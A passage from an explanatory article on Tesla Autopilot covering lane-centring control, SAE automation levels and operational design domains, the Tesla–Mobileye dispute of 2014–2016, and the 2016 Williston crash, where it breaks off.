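# Tesla Autopilot, Mobileye's lane-keeping technology and the use of driver assistance outside its design limits

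## Lane keeping, partial automation and the operational design domain

Tesla Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. Tesla released it in October 2015, and the first version relied on a camera system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time and could switch the system on along roads where Tesla's manual advised against it. Fatal crashes followed, then a federal recall in 2023 and a jury verdict against Tesla in 2025. Carmakers, regulators and courts still disagree about whether the driver or the car should keep such a feature within the conditions it was designed for, and about how many crashes limiting its use this way would prevent.

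Several lane features have overlapping names. Lane departure warning sounds a tone or shakes the wheel when the car drifts towards a line, but does not steer. Lane-keeping assist steers briefly to bring the car back when it nears the edge of its lane. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of the lane; Tesla sells its version as Autosteer. Researchers and some carmakers also use "lane keeping assist" for lane centring, so the term can refer to either a correction lasting a second or two or continuous steering.

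Two more features control the car's speed. Adaptive cruise control, which Tesla calls Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the sensors indicate an imminent collision. Engineers designed the early versions for rear-end collisions, not for crossing-path collisions, in which another vehicle crosses or turns across the car's path.

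Engineers distinguish these features by how long they act. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, a feature counts as automation only if it performs part of the driving on a "sustained" basis, both during and between events on the road. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control qualify, but emergency braking and lane-keeping assist do not, because they intervene only momentarily and do not change the driver's role.

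### From camera image to steering angle

Many times a second, a lane-centring feature detects the lane lines, calculates the car's position between them and turns the front wheels slightly. Carmakers keep most of their production software secret, but researchers who build test vehicles publish theirs, and this basic design is standard.

*Development of a Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the classical way of finding lane lines. The software turns the image grey, blurs it to suppress noise, and converts it to a bird's-eye view, so that lines which converge towards the horizon run parallel. A Hough transform, which counts how many edge points lie on each candidate line, then picks out parallel pairs a plausible distance apart. Finally, a small search window slides along each line and collects the pixels that belong to it. Newer systems find the lines with a neural network trained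 on road images, which performs better, according to *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

The pixels then have to become geometry. The robot car in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) fits a parabola to each line:

x = a₂y² + a₁y + a₀

Here y is the distance ahead, x is the distance to the side, and the three a's are the numbers that make the curve fit. Averaging the left line's numbers with the right line's gives the lane's centreline. The car's offset is its sideways distance from that centreline, and its heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction the lane runs. If the centreline's slope is m = 2a₂y + a₁, the size of that angle is arctan(m). The curvature κ (kappa) is one divided by the radius of the bend, and for the parabola it equals 2a₂ / (1 + m²)^(3/2). Auriga's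 software averages the offset and heading error over a range of distances ahead, because a reading at a single point is less stable.

A simple law turns these quantities into a steering command:

δ = Lκ − k₁e − k₂ψ

- δ (delta) is the angle of the front wheels in radians, counting left as positive.
- L is the wheelbase, the distance in metres between the front and rear axles.
- κ is the lane's curvature, positive for a left-hand bend.
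- e is the offset in metres, positive when the car sits left of centre.
- ψ (psi) is the heading error in radians, positive when the car points left of the lane's direction.
- k₁ and k₂ are gains, numbers an engineer picks to set how strongly the car corrects.

The first term is feed-forward and turns the wheels as far as the bend requires before any error builds up. The other two are feedback terms, which correct existing errors. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) uses the same quantities in a fuller model that also allows for tyre slip.

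As an example with invented values, let L be 3 m, k₁ be 0.005 radians per metre and k₂ be 0.2. On a straight road, a car 0.3 m left of centre and pointing one degree (0.0175 radians) to the left gets a command of −0.0015 − 0.0035 = −0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees to the right.

Without the feed-forward term, the feedback terms must supply the whole steering angle in a bend, and they supply nothing unless there is an error to act on. A left-hand bend of 600 m radius needs a steering angle of 3/600 = 0.005 radians, so with these gains the car would have to run a metre outside the centre of the lane to produce it. Designers can also correct this offset in other ways. *An Optimized Density-Based Lane Keeping System for A Cost-Efficient Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2025) adds an integrator, a term that grows for as long as an offset persists, while *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control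 Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) treats curvature as a disturbance to estimate and cancel.

At motorway speed, a small steering error can quickly take a car out of its lane. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) with a heading error of one degree moves sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or about 0.52 m/s. If the car is 1.9 m wide and centred in a 3.6 m lane, it has 0.85 m to spare on each side and reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. If the software loses the lane lines at the start of a bend of 600 m radius and holds the wheels straight, the car reaches the line in about 1.1 seconds. Before then, the driver has to notice the fault, understand it and turn the wheel.

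### How production cars lose the lane

For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) rented Honda, Toyota, Tesla, Ford, Kia, Hyundai and other cars in Tampa, Florida, from the summer of 2024. They recorded more than 130 hours of driving with a windscreen camera and a connection to each car's internal data network. On ordinary roads in good conditions, lane centring, which they call "lane keeping assist", kept the cars within about 0.15 m of the lane's centre. In a follow-up, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures by whether they occurred in perception, planning or control.

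Perception failed most clearly where lane markings contrasted poorly with the road. On a pale road with white lines, one car swung 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left while a large truck was passing on the left. A 0.8 m swing would leave a margin of five centimetres in the lane of the worked example. That measurement is slightly uncertain because the windscreen device that recorded it also had trouble detecting the lines. In a sudden downpour, another car drifted more than a metre and the automated steering disengaged, so the driver had to slow down with blurred vision.

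In a planning failure, the system detects real lane lines but follows them onto the wrong path. In one recording the right-hand line split in two, one branch following the main road and the other an exit, and the car veered towards the off-ramp. The averaging step may explain this. If the detected right boundary swings three metres away with the exit, the computed centreline moves a metre and a half in the same direction, and the steering law centres the car on the wrong path. At a merge, OpenLKA recorded steady, high-confidence detection of both lines, but the car still moved over because the apparent lane had suddenly widened. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred through a similar fork, and the researchers guess that its software follows whichever line has not changed.

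Control can fail even when the car has the right path. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide on a sharp left-hand bend because its steering could not build up fast enough. Makers cap the motor's steering torque so that it cannot startle or overpower the driver, but this also limits how hard the car can turn. In the follow-up's model, the required rate of change of torque rises with the cube of speed, so entering the same bend twice as fast requires eight times the rate.

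Faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves were the most common single factors in the failures. These results do not give a failure rate for everyday driving, because the Tampa drivers sought out difficult roads and the follow-up's failure set consisted of moments when a car had strayed more than 0.25 m or its steering had disengaged.

### Seconds of steering and half-hours of steering

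A system good enough to sell as lane-keeping assist may not be good enough to sell as lane centring, even though the two can share a camera, a chip and most of their software. Lane centring steers continuously, while lane-keeping assist steers only when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, so lane centring has many more opportunities to make a dangerous error.

In another example with invented numbers, lane detection fails badly once in every two hours of driving. On a half-hour trip, lane-keeping assist might steer five times for three seconds each, or 15 seconds in all. The expected number of faults that occur while it is steering is 15/7,200, or about 0.002. Lane centring with the same equipment steers for the whole 1,800 seconds, which is 120 times as long, so the expected number is 0.25.

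The driver's role also changes. With lane-keeping assist, the driver is already steering. If the feature misses a drift, the car is no worse off than one without it, and if it nudges the wrong way, the driver normally has hands on the wheel to resist. With lane centring, the driver has stopped steering and must notice a fault before correcting it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a driver who is steering fails to catch one fault in 1,000, and a driver who is only watching fails to catch one in 50. Uncaught faults then occur once in 480,000 trips with lane-keeping assist and once in 200 with lane centring. These figures are not estimates, but they show that the two effects multiply, so a fault rate that is negligible for one feature can be serious for the other. Safety then depends on whether the driver catches the faults, which is why Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*,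 treats the supervising driver's ability to intervene effectively as the key to the safety of such features.

Exposure also has a benefit, since during the same half-hour lane centring holds the lane at moments when a tired driver might have wandered out of it. Which effect is larger cannot be determined by arithmetic. The fault rate varies with the lane markings, weather, bends and junctions, and therefore with where the driver switches the feature on.

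### The SAE levels and the stated domain

SAE International sorts features into six levels according to how they divide the work of driving between person and system.

| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
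| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to act at once |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving within its domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving within its domain and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the same on any road a person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

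Lane centring alone is Level 1, but combined with adaptive cruise control, as in Autopilot, it is Level 2. SAE International (2021) tells drivers on its summary chart that at Levels 1 and 2 "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The level depends on what the maker intended, so a driver who stops watching does not turn a Level 2 car into a Level 3 one.

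Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain. *J3016* defines this as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Those conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. Several of the standard's examples specify access-controlled freeways. Because traffic enters and leaves these roads only by ramps, restricting a feature to them removes most crossing-path collisions.

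The definition of a real operational design domain can be short. The Autoware Foundation's *ODD Definition*, for an open-source highway feature that a driver must supervise, requires a highway with clearly marked lanes, fair weather and visibility, speeds up to 70 mph and no roadworks. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines a toy domain with three statements: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its domain only while all three are true.

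A computer can check part of an operational design domain. A car can compare its position with a map to learn the type of road, and it knows its own speed. Glare, spray and worn paint are harder to check because they come and go within seconds and maps don't record them. The industry also has not agreed on how to write a domain down. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people, most of them at carmakers and their suppliers, all of whom said that the format lacked standardisation. According to the paper, nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety outside the domain.

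Under *J3016*, Level 3 and 4 features monitor the limits of their operational design domain and do not engage or run outside them, which is domain enforcement. The standard contrasts these with Level 1 and 2 features, for which the maker sets the domain and defines proper use, and the driver decides when switching the feature on is appropriate. This describes common practice, but *J3016* imposes no requirements, and ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), an equivalent edition of the same text, states that use of the document is entirely voluntary. A maker can add domain enforcement to a Level 2 feature or leave it out without changing the feature's level.

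Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is attentive, usually by sensing torque on the steering wheel or by pointing a camera at the driver's face. The hands-off interval is the time a driver can go without touching the wheel before a warning comes. These checks don't cover where the feature is being used, so a driver can pass all of them on a road where it should not be running.

There is a reasonable case for letting the driver decide whether conditions fall within the operational design domain, since the driver can see the rain and the roadworks and is supposed to be watching anyway. But the driver has to know the limits, typically from an owner's manual, and apply them when the feature seems to be working well. A straight, freshly painted road with side turnings can suit the camera as well as a motorway does, until a truck pulls across. Safety engineers use the term "foreseeable misuse"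 for use that breaks the instructions but that the maker could have predicted. They expect the design to guard against it, and a line in the manual is the weakest safeguard.

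## How Mobileye's camera system became Tesla's hands-free Autopilot, 2014 to 2016

Tesla listed limits on Autopilot's use in the owner's manual but enforced few of them in the car. By early 2016 the software could roughly identify the type of road and used this to cap the car's speed, but the driver still decided whether to turn on automatic steering. Government investigators later documented this design in detail. Tesla's reasons for it are harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from a public dispute between Tesla and Mobileye in 2016, when both companies had reputations to protect.

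### One camera, one chip and what Tesla built around them

Mobileye sells chips and software that pick out vehicles, people and lane lines in a camera image. In 2016 it had 27 carmakers as customers, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). *Why Mobileye Is Parting Ways With Tesla* (24/7 Wall St., 2016) reported that Mobileye expected only about 1% of that year's revenue to come from Tesla.

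The Model S carried Mobileye's third-generation chip, the EyeQ3, connected to a single forward-looking camera. The chip handled 0.25 trillion operations a second on three watts of power, according to Mobileye's 2018 company presentation *Towards Autonomous Driving*. Its successor, the EyeQ4, had ten times the computing power but did not enter series production until March 2018. The EyeQ3's basic job was to find vehicles and lanes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla's system also read speed-limit signs through the camera and combined them with satellite positioning and commercial road data to determine the type of road and its limit.

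By the time Tesla released Autopilot, the chip also ran two newer functions based on neural networks. "Semantic free-space" uses every pixel to separate open road from kerbs, barriers and moving objects. "Holistic path prediction" uses the whole scene to estimate where the car should drive, which could help where painted lines are missing or misleading. Mobileye (2015) announced both with its financial results on 3 November 2015. That day its chief executive, Ziv Aviram, told analysts that Mobileye's first deep-learning functions had launched on Tesla's Autopilot, according to transcript extracts in *Juicy tidbits on Autopilot, deep learning, Tesla's advantage* (2015), a post on a Tesla owners' forum. A feature that only nudges a drifting car back into its lane has little use for a continuous estimate of the path ahead, so Mobileye was supplying software for continuous steering, and it knew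 that Tesla was using it that way.

Tesla supplied the other sensors and nearly everything the driver used. From October 2014 it built the Model S with a forward radar and electrically assisted brakes as well as the camera, ITS International's *Your Tesla Autopilot has arrived* (2015) reported. The car also had twelve ultrasonic sensors. Autosteer used all three kinds of sensor and steered by the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead, according to *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the first defect investigation into Autopilot by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Tesla also collected driving data from its customers' cars to improve the system, and Aviram told the analysts that Mobileye had no part in this.

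Mobileye supplied the perception system, while Tesla decided how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, on which roads the steering would engage, and what to call the product.

### Similar parts in other cars

Mercedes-Benz had sold a very similar package, Distronic Plus, since 2013. Mercedes and other established carmakers described such systems as assistance and avoided words like "auto", as MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) pointed out.

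The NTSB lists Infiniti, Mercedes, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that, much like Tesla's, combined automated steering with automated speed control and checked on the driver by sensing torque on the steering wheel. Cars that use this method can differ in strictness, since one may warn the driver after 15 seconds and another after five minutes. A United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018, called for a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute. The rule did not bind the cars of 2015, but it shows that European regulators wanted a short interval.

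Some rival manuals were blunter than Tesla's. BMW's stated that its adaptive cruise control would not slow for cross traffic, while Tesla's listed a few situations and then warned broadly that the features might fail for many other reasons. NHTSA thought Tesla's information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be". In 2017, General Motors went beyond written warnings by limiting its Super Cruise system, which also ran on a Mobileye chip, to mapped roads.

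Concern about these packages extended beyond Tesla. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, attached an alert to 14 of the 280 model-year-2017 vehicles it reviewed because buyers could order them with semi-autonomous features. The magazine wanted carmakers to take stronger steps in designing and marketing such cars.

### October 2015: version 7.0

Tesla released version 7.0 of its software on 14 October 2015. It went to as many as 60,000 Model S owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Tesla sent the update over the air, adding automatic steering to cars that people had already been driving for months.

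At the launch, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Autosteer a "beta" feature and conceded that some people might take their hands off the wheel, adding "We do not advise that", as OSNews reported. But he also said that Tesla wanted hands on the wheel "just in case", and that in the long term people would not need them there, according to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves* (2015). A driver could reasonably have taken the instruction as a precaution for the first few months. Tesla's own announcement, carried by Electronic Specifier as *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*, compared Autopilot to the systems airline pilots use in clear conditions and described the driver as "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car".

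Within a week, owners had posted videos of themselves driving hands-free on highways, country lanes and suburban streets. One admitted ignoring the warnings until his car swerved across a double yellow line towards an oncoming vehicle. He wrote that he avoided a head-on collision only by pulling sharply on the wheel. The videos show that the car allowed hands-free driving on roads the manual excluded, and that Tesla had public evidence of this within days, but they are too few to show how many owners drove this way.

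Alain Kornhauser, who directed Princeton University's transportation programme and drove a Mercedes with Distronic Plus, told MIT Technology Review that drivers don't necessarily know when such a car goes from tracking well to being confused. Tesla spokesperson Khobi Brooklyn answered that the company was very clear it was building features to assist the driver, and had informed customers through release notes, the manual and e-mails. Researchers later recorded failures in Tampa that fit Kornhauser's description.

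Aviram gave Mobileye's view in the same call with analysts on 3 November. He was "very happy" with Tesla's launch and called the product the best "Lane Keeping Assist" available, using that term in its wider sense, because the car steered continuously. He said a true autopilot would come the next year, with several cameras covering every direction around the car. He described Tesla's current system as "just a mono camera looking forward", with very limited input. He also said that some people were abusing the system by driving much faster than Tesla recommended, and that some of them might get into trouble.

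Aviram's remarks are useful evidence because he made them while the two companies were still on good terms. Mobileye evidently thought at the time that the hardware was too limited for the name Autopilot. But the abuse he described was speeding, and in those extracts he did not object to drivers taking their hands off the wheel.

### January 2016: version 7.1

Musk said he was concerned that drivers were doing "crazy things", and Tesla modified the system in January 2016. The NTSB later described how the modified software, version 7.1, behaved.

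| Situation | What version 7.1 did |
|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt unlatched | Would not switch on |
| No lane markings detected | Would not steer |
| Speed limit unknown | Capped the cruising speed at 45 mph and displayed a "restricted road" message |
| Road without a central divider | Treated it as "non-preferred"; on one Florida road with a 60 mph limit, allowed 65 mph |
| Road in Tesla's "preferred" class | Allowed up to 90 mph |
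| Hands off the wheel above 45 mph | Gave a first warning after one to five minutes, later when following another car |
| Hands off the wheel at 45 mph or below | Gave no warning unless the bend was sharp enough |
| Junctions, driveways and crossing traffic | Did not restrict use |

At 70 mph, a car covers almost six miles in five minutes. In the previous section's example, a car that lost track of the lane at the start of a gentle bend reached the line in about a second. The warnings could therefore do nothing about an individual steering fault. At best they could get drivers into the habit of paying attention, but prompts every few minutes are a weak way to do that.

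According to the manual, Autosteer was for highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed the feature for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, which is a looser condition because a divided highway can have side roads and private driveways all along it. Tesla's "preferred" class included at least one such highway. NHTSA and the NTSB agree that the software did not block Autosteer on any type of road.

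Tesla therefore had the means to roughly enforce Autopilot's operating domain in early 2016, but it used them only to limit speed. There were reasons not to go further, since road maps contain errors and a strict rule would have taken the feature away from attentive drivers on quiet divided roads where it worked well. But Tesla was already relying on the same map to determine whether to allow 90 mph, a decision at least as serious as whether to allow automatic steering.

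### Braking for vehicles that cross the road

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The crash drew attention to a limit of the braking system that most owners probably didn't know about.

In a statement on 1 July (date from ITPro's *Tesla Autopilot supplier Mobileye cuts ties with electric car maker*), Dan Galves, Mobileye's chief communications officer, said that current automatic emergency braking was for rear-end collisions and that makers had not designed it to respond to vehicles crossing from the side. He said Mobileye would add detection of vehicles turning across the path from 2018, and Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, would include it in its ratings from 2020.

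Tesla replied later that day that Autopilot "was designed in-house" and combined dozens of components from Tesla and its suppliers. It said that since January 2016 the car had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in its path, provided the radar signal was consistent. Tesla attributed the car's failure to brake at Williston to the combination of the trailer's high white side and a radar reflection that resembled an overhead sign. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* printed both companies' statements.

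The two companies were partly talking about different layers of software. Mobileye's chip identified vehicles by comparing camera images with a large collection of images of vehicles' rear ends, so it would not identify the side of a trailer as a target. Tesla's added layer could work without recognising a vehicle, as long as the camera detected something in the way and the radar confirmed it. The NTSB describes such a function in Tesla's cruise control, which supports Tesla's claim to have gone beyond Mobileye's braking.

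Radar has difficulty confirming that a truck is crossing ahead. Automotive radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking. For a truck crossing at a right angle, the distance shrinks at the car's own speed, just as it does for a fixed sign above the road. Software that braked hard for every such reflection would also brake for signs and bridges. NHTSA notes that a government-sponsored industry project reported in 2011 that test systems recognised a crossing vehicle very late or not at all, and that tuning the brakes to respond would risk more false activations.

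NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a comparable Mercedes shortly after the crash. Both avoided collisions in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path. The agency also surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none indicated that its systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. Mobileye had described the technology accurately, while Tesla, with the phrase "any interruption", had promised more than the car delivered on the test track. Mobileye did not know whether Tesla had modified the system for cross traffic, the Associated Press reported in *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* (Krisher, 2016).

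Because of this limit, drivers had to watch closely enough to brake for themselves on any road with crossing traffic, which made the type of road more important.

### The split and the two accounts of it

On 26 July 2016 Mobileye announced that its work with Tesla would not extend beyond the EyeQ3. Amnon Shashua, its chairman and chief technology officer, told investors that more advanced automation needed an extremely high level of safety and that there was "much at stake here, to Mobileye's reputation" (IndustryWeek, *Mobileye Parts Ways with Tesla*, 2016). Musk blamed Mobileye's pace of development for the split, which he thought suffered because Mobileye had to support hundreds of models for older carmakers. An unnamed source inside Tesla said that the carmaker planned to move to its own camera software (Korosec, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car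 Tech*, 2016). Seven months earlier Musk had insisted that Tesla would stay with Mobileye.

The dispute became bitter over three days in September. On the 14th Shashua told Reuters that Mobileye had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". He said Autopilot was a driver-assistance system not designed to cover all possible crash situations safely, and that Tesla was sending mixed messages by boasting about it while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The previous November, Aviram had praised Tesla for being willing to "push the envelope faster and more aggressively" than any other carmaker.

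Tesla answered that it had never described Autopilot as autonomous or self-driving. A spokeswoman said the company had "continuously educated customers", reminding them that they were responsible for keeping their hands on the wheel, staying alert and being ready to take control at all times. The next day, she said that when Mobileye learned future versions of Autopilot would use Tesla's own vision system, it tried to force Tesla to stop developing it, pay Mobileye more and use Mobileye's products in later cars (Reuters, *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye*, Fortune, 2016). Tesla refused. Mobileye then withdrew support for future hardware and, according to Tesla, issued public statements implying that safety was the reason.

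Mobileye responded on 16 September with a statement that Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) printed in full. It made these claims:

- From May 2015, Shashua had raised safety concerns with Musk about hands-free use of Autopilot.
- At a later face-to-face meeting, Musk confirmed that activation would be "hands on".
- Tesla nevertheless released Autopilot in late 2015 "with a hands-free activation mode".
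- Mobileye then made substantial efforts to gain more control over the project, to steer it towards "a proper functional safety system".
- After the Williston crash Tesla blamed the camera and then the radar, which convinced Mobileye that the relationship could not continue.
- Mobileye knew little about Tesla's vision work beyond the existence of a small team.

Reuters could not verify that the exchanges between the two executives took place, and Mobileye declined to supply evidence beyond its filing, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016). Mobileye's claims are one side's account, but they carry somewhat more weight than a remark to a reporter because the company made them in a filing with the US securities regulator, where a false statement can bring penalties. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate, but its detailed reply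 came the day before the filing and did not address what Musk had said at the meeting.

Even if Musk gave the assurance, its meaning is unclear. "Hands on" could mean hands on the wheel when the driver switches the system on, or throughout the drive. Tesla's manual called Autosteer "a hands-on feature", and the display showed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel each time a driver activated it. Tesla could cite these written instructions as evidence that it had kept its word, but the software waited minutes before reminding drivers to follow them.

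Mobileye's statements in early 2015, before the reported warnings to Musk, make its objection plausible. Globes' *Mobileye moves closer to automated driving* reported that when Mobileye presented the EyeQ4, it linked planning for hands-free driving to that chip, with eight cameras and data from other sensors. The company therefore had reason to be uneasy about hands-free driving on the previous chip with one camera.

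Mobileye's conduct after the release also gives some support to Tesla's version. It kept supplying chips for months after the hands-free videos appeared, praised the product to investors, and left only after a death, by which time Tesla was building a replacement for its technology. Electrek noted that Mobileye's statement did not rebut the charge that it had used its chip supply as leverage. Tesla accounted for only 1% of Mobileye's revenue, hardly enough to justify a dispute by itself, but its example might have encouraged larger customers to develop their own vision software. Mobileye could have been worried about both safety and a new competitor, which would be consistent with either account.

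Tesla itself provided the more useful evidence on foreseeable misuse. During its investigation, NHTSA issued a special order requiring Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or use Autopilot outside its preferred conditions, so the company had foreseen the problem regardless of what Shashua told Musk in 2015. In January 2017, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk from such misuse. It closed the case without finding a defect but reserved the right to return to the subject.

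### Mobileye's later case for a map

In a 2018 presentation, Mobileye gave a technical reason for its position on hands-free driving. It said that "sensing alone" cannot detect the drivable path robustly enough for safe hands-free control. Mobileye proposed adding a detailed map, the Roadbook, to the forward camera.

Cars already on the road would build the map. Each car's chip would record the lanes and fixed landmarks it passed and upload about 10 kb of data per kilometre. A central system would merge the recordings from many cars. A car using the map would recognise landmarks around it and work out its position to within about 10 centimetres, accurately enough to locate the lane even when the camera could not see the lines. Many landmarks are usually in view, so losing a few does little harm.

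A map of lanes would help with several of the failures in the Tampa recordings. Where the right-hand line splits at an exit, the map would show both branches, so the car would not have to rely on the camera alone to choose between them. Worn paint and glare would matter less because the car could locate itself by signs and poles. Roadworks would remain a problem until the map was updated. The map would not help with a truck pulling across the road, though it would let the car tell a motorway from a road with junctions.

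Mobileye was selling the map when it made this argument, two years after leaving Tesla, so the slide doesn't prove what Shashua said in 2015. But it is consistent with Aviram's complaint about the "very limited input" from one camera, which predates the quarrel. The slide also counts somewhat against Mobileye, because if a camera alone could not support safe hands-free driving, the company had supplied the camera system for a car that allowed hands-free driving, and kept supplying it after seeing the results.

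### Was the feature "left on all the time"?

Tesla built a lane-centring product, and Mobileye supplied path-prediction software for it. People often summarise these events as Tesla taking a limited lane-keeping feature and leaving it on all the time. It is fair to call the system limited, because it had a single camera and could not brake for crossing vehicles, but "lane-keeping" is misleading if it suggests a system meant for brief corrections that Tesla allowed to run continuously.

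To use Autosteer, the driver had to fasten the seat belt, start the adaptive cruise control and then engage the steering, and the car had to detect lane markings. If the driver ignored every warning, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. But Autosteer had no limit on total use. In version 7.1, a touch on the wheel cleared the warning and restarted the interval, as often as the driver liked. A driver could cover a whole journey this way on nearly any road with visible lines. The NTSB's account of the software is enough to establish this, without evidence from Mobileye or the videos.

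Tesla tightened the warnings in version 8 of its software, released on 23 September 2016, a week after Mobileye's filing. A driver who triggered three alerts now lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. Musk said drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when following another car at highway speed. The timing of the warnings now depended partly on the type of road, but drivers could still turn on Autosteer wherever the lane markings were good enough.

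## Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019: two cars that drove under crossing trucks

Two Tesla drivers died in Florida, almost three years apart, when their cars drove under the trailers of trucks crossing divided highways. Autopilot was on in both cars, and neither driver braked. Between the crashes, Tesla replaced Mobileye's camera system with its own and shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, but drivers could still use Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic. Comparing the crashes therefore helps show how much the camera supplier and the type of road each mattered.

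### Williston, 7 May 2016

At 4:36 on a clear Saturday afternoon, a 2015 Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof. It continued through a culvert and two fences, broke a utility pole and stopped in a front yard, about 910 feet beyond the truck. The driver, a 40-year-old man, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

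Either driver could have prevented the crash. The road is straight but drops from a low crest west of the junction, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers had a clear line of sight of 1,132 feet. At 74 mph, the car covered that distance in 10.4 seconds. NHTSA (2017) reconstructed the crash separately and concluded that the Tesla driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 420 feet to stop. Such a driver could have stopped short of the truck even after noticing it only four seconds before the impact.

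The car's log shows no braking or change in steering. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision. A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, and thought the car would have to slow down.

The NTSB could not determine why the driver wasn't watching the road. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or mechanical failure. His phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but examinations of the phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but investigators could not tell from the level whether he was impaired. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

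Most of the evidence about Autopilot came from Tesla. The NTSB sent its team to Florida more than two months after the crash, and no commercial tool could read the car's log, so investigators relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret it. The figures are not favourable to Tesla, which is some reason to trust them.

### Twenty-five seconds of detected hands

The driver's last trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in all:

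25 / (37 × 60) = 25 / 2,220 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1% of the time

The longest stretch without detected hands lasted almost six minutes.

This percentage may understate how long he touched the wheel. The car detected hands indirectly, through small changes in torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands usually registers, but Tesla told the NTSB during a later investigation that a light touch sometimes does not. Still, the pattern of warnings suggests that this driver mostly took the wheel when prompted. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, the same number of times it detected his hands, and followed six of those warnings with a chime.

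The torque check can also make the opposite, more dangerous error of registering a driver as engaged when they are reading a phone with a hand resting on the wheel. Because driving is mainly a visual task, the NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for the driver's attention.

The car in this crash ran version 7.1 of the software, which waited between one and five minutes above 45 mph before its first warning. NHTSA gives the timing of the steps that followed if the driver did nothing:

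1. The instrument panel displayed a message to hold the wheel.
2. After 15 seconds, a chime sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a louder chime sounded.
4. After another five seconds, the car began slowing to a stop in its lane.

At Williston the sequence never reached the louder chime, because the driver always responded in time.

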